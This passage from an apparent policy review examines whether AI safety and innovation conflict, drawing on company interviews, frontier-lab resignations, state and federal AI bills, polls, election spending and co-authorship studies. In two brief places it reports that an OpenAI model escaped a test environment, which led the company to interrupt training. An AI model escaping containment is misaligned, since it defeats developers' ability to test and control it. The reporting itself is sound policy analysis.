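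Kate's account is one person's experience, and Ali and colleagues did not compare her results with those of someone who used the word "ethics" in the same meetings. The researchers also interviewed only a minority of the more than 150 people they contacted. Many refused because of confidentiality agreements, advice from company lawyers or worries about privacy. Staff with the most serious stories may have been the least free to tell them, and people with no complaints may not have bothered to reply.

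### Raising the question earlier

Much of the conflict over launches arises because reviews come late. Gabriel, an ethics specialist at a large technology company, told Ali and colleagues that major suggestions near the end of a project annoy teams, and that most of the anger would disappear if the discussion happened at the beginning. By the end, a team may have collected the data, trained the model and promised customers a date. Fixing a problem with the data can then mean training the model again, when discussing it at the start would have taken an afternoon.

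In *Making the Right Thing*, Jung, Saxena and colleagues (2025) tried moving the discussion to the point when a company chooses what to build. They recruited 15 professionals with experience of AI products, including designers, data scientists, engineers and business strategists, and divided them into four teams. Each team met online for 90 minutes to assess six ideas for AI products while pretending to work for an education company.

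Working alone, participants first rated each idea by answering 15 questions. These came under three headings that product teams commonly use: whether people would want the product, whether the company could build it and whether the company could afford to. The researchers put questions about harm under the same headings. For example, the risk of harm to users came under whether people would want the product, next to potential revenue. The team then compared answers and placed the idea on a chart of risks and benefits.

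All four teams classed the same two ideas as high risk and low benefit. One was a system that would grade teachers from classroom video, test scores and student evaluations. Participants expected it to be of medium or high value to school administrators, but decided that the danger to teachers outweighed the money it could earn. The other would monitor pupils' faces, eyes and posture during exams for signs of cheating. The objections to it were both ethical and practical. The system might mistake a nervous pupil for a cheat, signs of nervousness vary between cultures, and data good enough to tell nervousness from cheating would be intrusive and expensive to collect.

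The teams proposed alternatives as well as rejecting ideas. For a tool that would mark school essays, one participant suggested a companion for teachers that offered example essays for comparison instead of a score. Another wanted to sell it to students preparing for exams. The discussion of risk thus led to new product ideas when changing course took almost no work, because nobody had written any software yet. This is the best case against the organisational claim in the research on companies, because a team that abandons a bad idea in the first week can spend the following months on a better one.

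But the study was small, and rejecting an idea was easy. The participants had not invented the ideas, had no bonus or deadline at stake and would never have to tell an investor that they had dropped a product. The researchers had deliberately included some risky ideas, and their description of the teacher system said that it would help school districts lay off staff. The advertisement for participants did not mention ethics, so it was less likely to attract only people with a special interest in the subject, but it did say that the aim was to choose ideas with high benefits and low risks. The study also had no comparison group that assessed the same ideas without the questions about harm, and some teams might have rejected classroom surveillance anyway.

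Most participants said they had no part in deciding which new products to build. Those who did said board members and investors overruled the final choice in favour of ambitious, risky projects. Participants from start-ups sometimes had only a few days to produce a first version. An early review can save time only if the people who attend it have some say in what happens next.

### Accounts from frontier laboratories

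Deng and colleagues list frontier laboratories such as OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind among the places that researchers still need to study. Most of the 161 studies concern older kinds of machine learning, and findings about a bank's credit model may not apply to a company training the most capable models. The public knows about safety work in these laboratories largely from people who resigned and from their employers' replies, and such accounts can show that something happens but not how often.

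Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's superalignment team, left the company in May 2024. OpenAI had set up the team the year before to work out how people could control AI much more capable than themselves, and had promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured at that point. On leaving, Leike wrote on X that the team had struggled to get enough computing power and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Sam Altman agreed that OpenAI had much more to do. In a longer reply, Altman and Greg Brockman defended the company's record and wrote that it would be acceptable to delay releases while OpenAI worked towards its safety standards.

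Leike's complaint was mostly about resources. Chips that run safety experiments can't train a new product at the same time, so the two compete even if no safety review delays a launch. This version of the organisational claim is harder to answer than the one about delay, because earlier discussion saves time but doesn't provide more chips.

In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if they got ahead of its ability to keep them safe. It removed its commitments to pause unilaterally in February 2026, and critics cited that decision in a public statement against the company in November. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the world might end up less safe.

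In this case, the competitive claim changed a company's internal rules. The argument is reasonable if rivals would continue and if a careful company at the frontier makes the others safer. But it applies whenever a pause would hurt the company, which is the only time a promise to pause matters. A company can still slow down without having promised to. Anthropic said that it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension" (Associated Press, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*, 2026). In November Dario Amodei disclosed a delay in training (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, 2026). But outsiders can hold a company to a published promise much more easily than to its own judgement at the time.

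Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after three years of research there and at OpenAI. In posts that reached more than 100 million people overnight, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that they were "gambling with our lives". He was more measured the next day in an interview with Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. He had worked at Anthropic for only four months and had not seen it compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he was afraid that it would, because people under pressure to race have to cut corners or "skip steps in the oversight process". His account is therefore first-hand evidence of the pressure and a prediction about its effects.

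Coxon also thought that people in the laboratories sometimes feared OpenAI and China too much, which helped them justify pressing on. If he is right, believing in a race has some of the same effect as the race itself has in the models, because it makes caution seem pointless. He left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he had no obvious financial reason to exaggerate the company's power, though he still held shares in OpenAI.

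Neither company immediately replied to the Associated Press. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, responded publicly the next day, speaking for himself. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hubinger agreed with Coxon about the danger and wrote that Anthropic was "trying its best" but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Amodei came closest to answering for the company when he said "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him", as quoted in the blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). His essay calling for a slowdown appeared four days after Coxon resigned, according to *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (The Straits Times, 2026).

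Coxon and his former colleagues therefore mostly agreed that the danger was real. Stanciuc describes people who see the danger and carry on because they think a less careful competitor would take their place. Coxon no longer accepted that reasoning, and Hubinger stayed. They would still disagree even if everyone at Anthropic cared more about safety than about products.

By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. It had recently interrupted its own training after a model escaped a test environment, which gives the reply some support. Both accounts could be accurate, since a company may stop after a frightening incident and still give its safety staff too little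 influence over routine work, which Robinson would have seen more of in his job.

These cases come from people with strong enough views to resign in public. Staff who raised a concern and got a good answer have no reason to announce it, and those who lost an argument and stayed may not want to risk their jobs. Some former employees could not speak freely. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements threatened departing staff with the loss of shares they had already earned if they refused to promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the threat after journalists reported it. The cases include almost no managers who decide launch dates and almost no one from xAI or the Chinese laboratories. Coxon worked on pretraining and Leike on alignment, so neither could say much about how a product manager at the same company weighs a safety test against a deadline.

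### Separating the framing from the incentives

Staff might resist safety work because they have learned to think of it as the opposite of innovation, or because their pay and promotion depend on shipping. A company can address the first cause by changing how it talks about safety, but the second requires it to change what it rewards.

None of these studies separates the effect of the framing from the effect of incentives. Kate changed her words, but she had no control group. When Jung and colleagues changed how they presented ethical questions, they also removed the usual deadlines and rewards, so either change could explain the teams' openness. Smith and colleagues' survey measured incentives but not whether respondents believed safety and innovation conflict. Deng and colleagues report no experiment that varied the description of safety work while keeping the deadline and rewards the same.

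A company with enough product teams could run an experiment on how teams respond to safety work. It would ask every team to do the same two-day test, calling it a safety review for half of them and a quality check for the other half. It would tell half of the teams in each group that the test counted towards their performance targets. Comparing the resulting four groups would show how much the wording and the reward each matter, and whether either works without the other. Recording launch dates and including some teams that did no test would also show whether the test delays launches, a measurement the organisational claim lacks.

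Until somebody does this, the interviews suggest that incentives are the larger cause. Ethics specialists met agreeable colleagues who ran out of time far more often than colleagues who rejected the idea of safety, and changing the vocabulary doesn't postpone a launch. But incentives and framing are hard to separate among executives, who decide what earns a promotion. An executive who believes that every week of testing is a week lost to a rival will reward people for shipping. The framing could then affect a product team that never hears it, through the targets its managers have to meet.

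## How legislators and voters respond to the framing

Legislators hear the safety-versus-innovation argument from companies, campaigners and one another, and many of them repeat it to voters. Few studies test whether it changes what legislators or voters do.

### An experiment with state legislators

The best of these studies is a field experiment from late 2021, reported in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023). Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 American state legislative offices an invitation to a webinar on AI policy. Each office received one of six messages at random. The messages emphasised either technological competition or ethics. For each theme, one version told a story, one gave expert information, and a control version only described the think tank.

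One story was about growing competition between the United States and China. Another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software. Schiff and Schiff measured engagement by whether anyone in the office clicked a link to the story or fact sheet, registered for the webinar or attended it.

Narratives raised engagement by 34% compared with the control message, and expert information by 28%. These are relative increases, not percentage points. Schiff and Schiff treat the two as equally effective. The economic and ethical themes also engaged offices equally, and Schiff and Schiff add in an article for the London School of Economics that this was true regardless of party.

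The result suggests that lawmakers care about AI as more than a source of growth. But a click shows interest rather than support. An aide might open the story about Williams to prepare a speech against limits on facial recognition, and a legislator who attends the webinar may still vote with the party leadership.

The emails also never presented ethics and competition as conflicting. Both subjects attracted attention, but the emails don't show how a legislator would respond to being told that protecting people like Williams would help China. Testing that would take two more messages, one presenting ethical rules as a burden on American companies and one as an advantage.

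American politics has also changed a great deal since the experiment took place in 2021, a year before ChatGPT appeared. At that time, no political committee was spending millions of dollars on AI. Legislators in states without an AI law were more likely to engage, and fewer states lack one now. An email about AI that seemed new in 2021 would now compete with messages from lobbyists, constituents and the White House.

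### What state committees wrote

Reports by state committees show which trade-offs officials name when they have months to study AI. In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) found that 31 states had set up AI committees. They analysed the 18 that had published reports, nearly all between 2023 and 2025.

Fifteen of the 18 committees listed responsible governance among their aims, 11 listed economic growth and ten listed better government services. The Arkansas committee wrote that AI would bring benefits only "when done safely and correctly", which makes safety a condition of innovation. Most committees described their task as balancing benefits and risks. That wording allows for a conflict between the two but does not imply that every safety measure reduces the benefits.

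The committees' reports gave more attention to benefits than to risks. For each sector, Migineishvili and colleagues gave each report zero points for not mentioning benefits, one for a brief mention and two for a substantial discussion, and they scored risks the same way. The maximum total across the 18 reports was 36. Benefits scored 30 and risks 21 for government services, and 23 and 17 for health. No committee mentioned any risk from AI in agriculture.

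Several committees worried about delay, mostly about delay in using AI. New Jersey's committee, for example, wrote that the learning curve "is too steep to allow delay" in adopting AI for state government. Hardly any committees considered slowing or refusing adoption. Faster adoption is compatible with the slowdown in training AI models that some laboratory leaders want.

Committees mainly named risks that concern the AI ethics community. Half the reports mentioned that AI works less well for some groups of people, and half mentioned a lack of transparency. Only about three raised cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm, and none raised the possibility of an AI system pursuing its own goals against human wishes. By contrast, 48% of the academic documents that Migineishvili and colleagues used for comparison discussed AI pursuing its own goals.

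The comparison is somewhat unfair to the committees, because those academic documents exist to classify risks, while many committees had the job of finding uses for AI. Industry influence may also explain some of the emphasis on benefits. Of 35 outside contributors to New Jersey's report, 19 came from industry and three from civic groups. However, the study doesn't test whether committees that heard from fewer companies wrote more about risk.

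### Polls that make people choose

In a Fox News poll from May 2026, 80% of registered voters wanted AI regulation to give priority to protecting the public interest, and 19% to promoting innovation (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). A Democratic and a Republican polling firm ran the survey, interviewing 1,002 people chosen at random from a national voter file. Neither the sponsor nor the sample gives much reason to expect a bias towards regulation. The parties differed little, with 83% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans choosing protection. Voters differed more by age, with 66% of those under 30 and 88% of those 65 and over choosing protection.

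The question itself contains the framing it measures. Voters who think testing helps innovation by making AI products better still had to choose one answer, and may well have chosen protection. The 80% therefore includes both voters who would give up some innovation and voters who see no conflict. The question also leaves out how much innovation is at stake. A voter might accept a month's delay to a new chatbot but not a ten-year delay to a cancer treatment.

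The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) shows how much voters' answers depend on the alternative they are offered. The institute, a think tank that tries to turn public concern about AI into regulation, surveyed 1,007 likely voters through opt-in online panels in June 2026. Most questions made respondents choose between two policies.

| Choice | Chose the first | Chose the second |
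|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards, or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Mandatory safety standards, or a ban on more powerful AI | 66% | 21% |
| A ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation | 63% | 17% |
| A focus on safety review, or on AI's opportunities | 69% | 19% |
| Required government review of top models, or voluntary review | 65% | 22% |
| A ban on local data centres, or data centres with no AI rules | 57% | 21% |
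| A ban on local data centres, or data centres with AI safeguards | 38% | 47% |

In one survey, support for banning more powerful AI was 63% when the only alternative was no regulation, but 21% when respondents could choose mandatory standards instead. A campaigner for a pause could quote the first figure and an opponent the second. The proposed ban would last only until research proved the systems safe, which probably made it more attractive.

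The institute's description of mandatory standards mentioned preventing AI from helping to create biological weapons or escaping human control, while its "no regulation" option left all responsibility for illegal activity with users. Few politicians defend the "no regulation" position, and even a16z would ask more of developers. The institute writes that it paired each option with the strongest objection to it, but a harder test would attach a drawback to the standards, such as more expensive AI services or a year's wait for the next model.

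Three other surveys asked about competition with other countries. Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* describes an April 2026 poll of 2,702 registered voters by Change Research, a polling firm that works mainly for Democrats. A majority preferred stricter rules even if this might give China the lead in AI. More Republicans favoured such rules than opposed them, though by a smaller margin than among Democrats. The article gives no percentages for this question.

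RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) seems to find the opposite. In a survey of 2,000 Americans in spring 2025, 72% rated the importance of US leadership in AI at 6 or more out of 10, and 37% rated it 10. RAND, a policy research organisation that funded the study from its own income and gifts, concluded that the public appears to consider winning the AI race a top national priority. But it did not ask respondents to rank leadership against safety or any other aim, so someone who rated leadership at 10 could value safety just as highly.

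Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) also asked about leadership without offering an alternative. Of 3,488 adults surveyed in June 2026, 43% thought it extremely or very important for the United States to lead, 34% somewhat important, and 22% not too or not at all important. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to consider it extremely or very important (54% to 34%).

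Pew, an independent research centre that recruits its own panel, also found that 12% of Americans thought the United States was ahead of China, while 36% thought China was ahead. This affects how to read the Change Research poll, because someone who already believes that China leads loses little by agreeing that strict rules could end America's lead. A respondent might also doubt that strict rules would have that effect, and so choose them without expecting to give anything up.

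The five surveys are consistent. Most Americans want safety rules, many also want their country to lead in AI, and a majority choose the rules when they have to pick. The surveys are much weaker evidence of what voters would do or give up for either aim. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 86% agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch, but respondents could agree without giving anything up, and none of the survey questions measured whether a candidate's position on AI would change anyone's vote.

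### State laws on frontier models

In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill with both aims in its name, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, or SB 1047. Developers that spent more than $100 million training a very large model would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down completely, and hire outside auditors to check their compliance. The state attorney general could have sued developers whose violations led to serious harm.

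OpenAI, Google, Meta and a16z opposed the bill, and many AI safety researchers supported it. After lawmakers weakened some provisions, Anthropic concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Opponents relied heavily on the regulatory claim and warned that the bill would drive companies out of California.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, warning that the bill risked "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement in favor of the public good". But he also objected that a law aimed only at the largest models could give people a false sense of security, since smaller models might be just as dangerous. This second objection was about safety, so the framing accounts for only part of his stated reasons.

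A year later Newsom signed SB 53, also sponsored by state senator Scott Wiener. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state, and it protects employees who raise concerns. It omits SB 1047's audit and shutdown requirements. Newsom now said California could protect the public while its AI industry continued to thrive.

The two bills make a useful comparison because the governor, sponsor and state were the same. But SB 53 was cheaper, so Newsom's decision to sign it was not simply a change of mind about whether safety and innovation conflict. A group of experts he had appointed after the veto had also recommended more transparency, and Anthropic had endorsed SB 53. The comparison therefore can't show which change persuaded him.

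New York made a similar change within a single bill, the RAISE Act. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments before signing it that December. The final law drops the prohibition and is close to SB 53, although it gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California allows 15 days for most incidents.

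Both states kept disclosure duties but dropped the strongest controls. Helen Toner's distinction between licences and transparency rules predicts this outcome better than the safety-versus-innovation framing does. Disclosure is also cheaper for companies, and many had already published safety policies voluntarily. The laws may still change what developers do, since a company that breaks a published commitment now risks a fine as well as criticism.

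### From a moratorium to federal safety duties

Opponents of state AI laws asked Congress to block them. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a large budget bill that included the ten-year moratorium Herbosch criticises. Supporters of the moratorium argued that 50 different sets of rules would slow American companies and help China. Critics, including many Republican governors and attorneys general, objected that Congress would be removing state protections without replacing them.

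Senator Ted Cruz tried to save the moratorium by agreeing on a shorter version with fellow Republican Senator Marsha Blackburn. It exempted some laws protecting children and musicians. Blackburn then withdrew her support, and on 1 July 2025 the Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1. Cruz himself voted to remove it because by then it was clearly going to fail, so the margin overstates the opposition and doesn't show that 99 senators rejected the regulatory claim.

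President Trump then signed Executive Order 14365 in December 2025. It declares that American AI companies must be "free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". It sets up a task force in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and tells officials to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws they consider too burdensome. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the order also asks for a bill that Congress could pass to override such laws.

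The two main federal proposals of 2026 combined safety duties with preemption, meaning that a national law would override state laws. In June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would cover frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They would have to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, defined as foreseeable risks of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion of property damage. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day.

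In return, states could not regulate the development of AI models for three years, though they could still regulate how the models are used. Trahan's office said that the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, and that state attorneys general could still enforce the standards. For frontier developers, the draft would mainly replace similar state rules with a national version.

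Both sponsors rejected the idea that safety and innovation are opposed. Obernolte wanted a framework that "promotes innovation, protects Americans from emerging risks", and Trahan wanted to meet the dangers of AI "without smothering American innovation". The strongest criticism Roll Call reported came from groups that want more safety. Brad Carson, head of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would stop states from dealing with new harms. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the attention to catastrophic risk but thought the bill offered too little protection to justify overriding state laws.

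They were arguing about who should make the rules and whether states may go further than Congress. A company could gain from a single set of rules, even strict ones, and a safety advocate could oppose the bill even though it contained the first binding federal duties of this kind. The polls can't settle this dispute. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 16% of voters would bar states from regulating AI, 20% would let states set their own rules indefinitely, and 50% would let states act until Congress passes a law. The institute combines the last two groups to report that 70% want states to keep some authority. One could equally combine the 50% with the 16% and find that two-thirds would let a federal law replace state laws, though they might change their minds if the federal law were weak.

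The Senate draft would go further than the House one. It would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and would let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A company could challenge the decision in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws. These details come from anonymous sources who spoke to Reuters, and the senators had not published a text.

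The negotiators were Cruz, Democrat Amy Klobuchar and Republican majority leader John Thune. Cruz had attacked AI safety standards in 2025, so his part in writing a bill that includes a power to block models is a striking change. He said the bill was about catastrophic biological and nuclear threats, which are separate from the work on bias he had attacked. The main unresolved question was who would run the safety tests, and Klobuchar insisted on a role for government experts.

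By late September the talks had stalled. Cruz said a committee vote would have to wait for the session after the election (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (News From The States, 2026) reported that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the election was a weak one on electricity costs.

### Election spending in 2026

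Both sides also used super PACs to try to influence who would sit in the next Congress. These political committees can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports a total of $79 million for AI super PACs across 68 House and Senate seats.

The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, were also among its biggest donors. Its main rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Dario Amodei gave Public First $1 million and that Anthropic gave millions to an associated non-profit on condition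 that the money not be spent on elections.

The biggest contest was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th district, where Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, ran. By Stan's figures, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing Bores and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge puts the combined total slightly lower, at $21.3 million. Bores came second, even though Public First had outspent Leading the Future. Leading the Future could claim that it had defeated an author of an AI law, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

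After the primaries, the industry became more cautious. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of the AI committees' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Its largest spending in a competitive race supported Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, whose opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Stan puts the network's spending on that race at $4.8 million, while White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, puts it at nearly $4.1 million.

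White also reports that super PACs from the cryptocurrency and AI industries spent $74.7 million on the losing side of competitive races and $28.3 million on the winning side. The totals are weak evidence about AI, because cryptocurrency groups spent more than $64 million of the $74.7 million trying to keep Sherrod Brown out of an Ohio Senate seat.

Supporters of stronger safeguards had mixed results too. Public First spent $600,000 against Gabe Evans, a Republican congressman from Colorado who lost to Manny Rutinel. In North Carolina, Guardrails Alliance, which campaigns for stronger AI regulation, spent $612,000 against a Republican whom Leading the Future had backed in her primary, and she lost. But Public First also spent $960,000 on the primary campaign of Rhett Marques, an Alabama Republican who later lost the general election.

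Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that most Republicans backed by either side lost in the closest races, and that Democrats won control of Congress. A national swing towards the Democrats would produce much the same results even if no voter cared about AI policy, so these races can't show that voters rejected the argument for light regulation.

The ballot measures are more direct evidence, because voters decided on AI infrastructure without choosing a candidate. They rejected data centres in 40 of 41 measures. But people can oppose a data centre because of its electricity use, its noise or the jobs that AI may replace, and have no opinion on whether OpenAI should test a model before releasing it. The votes show that Americans will restrict AI when they expect it to harm them locally, which only loosely supports the argument for safety.

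### Why some rules passed and others failed

The majorities in the polls have not produced a federal safety law, and earlier research helps to explain why. *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) compared about five million public Twitter messages on AI with messages from members of Congress between 2017 and 2020. Members of Congress tended to talk more about AI after the public did, but only when the public discussed AI's economic side, not its ethics.

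That seems to conflict with the email experiment, in which ethics and competition worked equally well. Both findings could be right if legislators will read about a wrongful arrest in private but prefer to talk about jobs and growth in public. The studies also covered different legislators. And the Twitter data show only which messages came first, so a news event might have prompted both reactions, the public's on one day and Congress's on the next.

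Incidents and warnings seem to have put safety on the agenda without settling what to do about it. In September 2026, after OpenAI's model had escaped its test environment and Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic, *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) described a broader willingness among lawmakers to regulate. But Obernolte and Trahan had published their draft in June, and Cruz had scheduled and cancelled a committee session before the August recess. The events of late summer may have encouraged the negotiators to consider stronger powers, but the talks had begun earlier, and they stalled a few weeks later.

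Lobbying fits the content of the bills better. The duties that companies fought hardest in California disappeared between SB 1047 and SB 53, and both federal drafts include preemption, which was the least popular option in the AI Policy Institute's survey when offered without conditions. Successful lobbying would produce this pattern, but so could bargaining. Republicans wanted preemption, Democrats wanted safety duties, and a bill that needs votes from both parties would probably contain some of each. The industry was also divided, and Anthropic spent money in support of stronger rules.

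The money may have had an effect despite the election losses. White argues that cryptocurrency groups gained influence in Congress because lawmakers feared them, and that small donations to candidates who are sure to win also buy or reward loyalty. Leading the Future's spending in safe seats could work the same way. If so, the effect would show up in committee votes and amendments during 2027, not in the election results. Sam Altman, whose company's president helped fund the network, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

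Support for AI regulation depends less on party among voters than among elected officials. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 82% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans preferred mandatory standards to no regulation. But California, New York and Illinois, the three states whose frontier safety laws Trahan's office listed, all have Democratic governors and legislatures. Democratic control made such laws more likely but did not guarantee them, as Newsom's veto shows.

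Both parties in Congress are also divided. Some Democrats want to compromise with Republicans and others want sweeping regulation, according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026). A leading House Democrat undercut the Obernolte-Trahan draft within a week of its release. Republicans split over the moratorium in 2025. The clearest obstacle is President Trump's opposition to regulation, which Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) linked to the lack of agreement in September. Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, but a safety law will still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses.

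## How the communities working on AI risk are divided

The safety-versus-innovation framing merges two separate disputes. The AI safety and AI ethics communities disagree about which harms deserve attention, and many people in both disagree with accelerationists about whether anyone should restrain AI development at all. A legislator who accepts the framing might wrongly expect everyone who worries about AI to be on the same side.

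Who counts as an ally or an opponent depends on which dispute people have in mind. Andreessen's manifesto treats safety and ethics work as a single enemy. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres instead group much of the safety community with the accelerationists. In 2023 they coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven ideologies that they consider connected. One of these is effective altruism, a movement that tries to find out how to do the most good and has strongly influenced AI safety research. Gebru and Torres argue that people who promise an AI utopia and people who predict extinction both use an imagined future to justify building ever more powerful systems.

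Critics reply that this puts people who want opposite things into one category. The grouping does describe policy views poorly, since one side wants to prevent superintelligence and the other wants to hasten it. It describes social circles better. Matthew Barnett, who doubts the case for slowing AI, recounts in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform* that a prominent effective altruist publicly called him a "sellout and traitor" for co-founding an AI start-up. Calling him a traitor suggests that the effective altruist once saw him as part of the same group.

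### Who writes papers with whom

The most detailed measurements of the distance between safety and ethics researchers are in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025). Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They searched them for 114 keywords typical of safety research, such as "reward hacking", and 102 typical of ethics research, such as "algorithmic bias". A language model then removed papers that were mainly about something else, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. In a sample of 120 decisions, the model agreed with each of two human annotators more than 90% of the time.

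Each paper's score is its number of safety keywords divided by its total number of safety and ethics keywords. A score of 1 means the paper is purely about safety, 0 means it is purely about ethics, and anything in between means it is mixed. Each author's score is calculated the same way from all their papers. Roytburg and Miller then linked authors who had written together and measured homophily, the share of links that join members of the same group.

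Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe work on safety, while Dev, Ella and Femi work on ethics. The three safety researchers have all written papers with one another, which makes three links. Dev has written with Ella, and Ella with Femi, which makes two more. The sixth link is a paper by Chloe and Dev. Five of the six links are within a field, so homophily is 5/6, or 83%. Four links involve a safety researcher, and three of those are within safety, so homophily for safety is 75%. For ethics, it is two out of three, or 67%. Both are lower than the overall figure because the link between Chloe and Dev is counted in each field's figure but only once in the total.

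The real network has similar proportions, with homophily of 83.1% overall, 73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics. If authors chose collaborators without regard to field, two groups of these relative sizes would have a homophily of about 51%. The difference is large, but it depends on how the study assigns people to groups.

Roytburg and Miller write that the 83.1% consists of collaborations between authors "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics". This is hard to believe because the network includes only authors with at least two papers and, by Roytburg and Miller's own counts, most of those authors work on both.

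| | Safety only | Ethics only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 6,442 papers | 44.6% | 45.9% | 9.5% |
| The 4,564 authors with two or more papers | 27.0% | 22.0% | 51.0% |

The three homophily figures are exactly consistent with each other if the calculation used two groups rather than three. Roytburg and Miller must therefore have left out the mixed authors or counted each of them as safety or ethics. Leaving them out would have produced a homophily of 100%, because a paper shared by a safety author and an ethics author would appear in both records and make one of them a mixed author. So the 83.1% almost certainly includes many mixed authors under one label or the other.

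In the small network, the joint paper makes both Chloe and Dev mixed, so only two of the six links, Ana's with Ben and Ella's with Femi, join people who work exclusively in the same field. The share of links within a field is 83% if everyone is labelled by their main field and 33% if the labels are strict. Roytburg and Miller do not give a strict figure for the real network.

Collaboration also makes authors look alike, because writing a safety paper together moves both authors' scores towards safety. Roytburg and Miller compared their network with versions in which they shuffled the labels at random, but this can't correct for the effect because the shuffled versions don't contain it. They could correct for it by classifying each author only on papers written without the co-author in question.

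The 51% figure also has a weakness, because the safety keywords include "testing" and "validation", so an ethics paper about testing hiring software could count as mixed. But fewer than a tenth of the papers are mixed, which suggests that many of the mixed authors have written separate papers in each field.

The claim about bridges between the fields is weaker. The paper's abstract says that 5% of papers supply more than 85% of the bridging connections, but the results table covers authors, not papers. The 5% of authors with the most co-authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest chains of collaborators between safety and ethics researchers. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels, the best-connected 5% still lay on 86.4% of the chains. These authors connect almost everyone in the network, so very little of the concentration is specific to links between safety and ethics.

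The results for distance are also mixed. A chain of at most five co-author links connects 16.9% of pairs of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% when the labels are assigned at random. But only 15.0% of pairs within ethics are connected this way. Ethics researchers are therefore slightly closer, on average, to safety researchers than to each other, probably because ethics research is itself scattered.

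Safety and ethics researchers seem to collaborate less than chance would predict. Roytburg and Miller call the divide a "schism", but that word is too strong, because about half the regular authors in these fields have published on both subjects. The study also measures only co-authorship, so it doesn't count people who read and cite each other without writing together, and it leaves out journals and preprints.

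### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harm

Ethics researchers often complain that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm AI is already doing. Before ChatGPT became famous, some experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, published in 2022, thought stories about superintelligence might distract the public from more pressing issues. The complaint became a public quarrel after the 2023 pause letter. That year the editors of *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", in an editorial that *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes.

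The simplest version of the argument is that attention, money and expert time are limited. Extinction is a vivid subject that takes a large share of them, which leaves less for people whom faulty software has denied a loan or a welfare payment. A second version is that talk of godlike machines advertises AI companies' products and lets the companies discuss rules for the future instead of rules for what they sell now.

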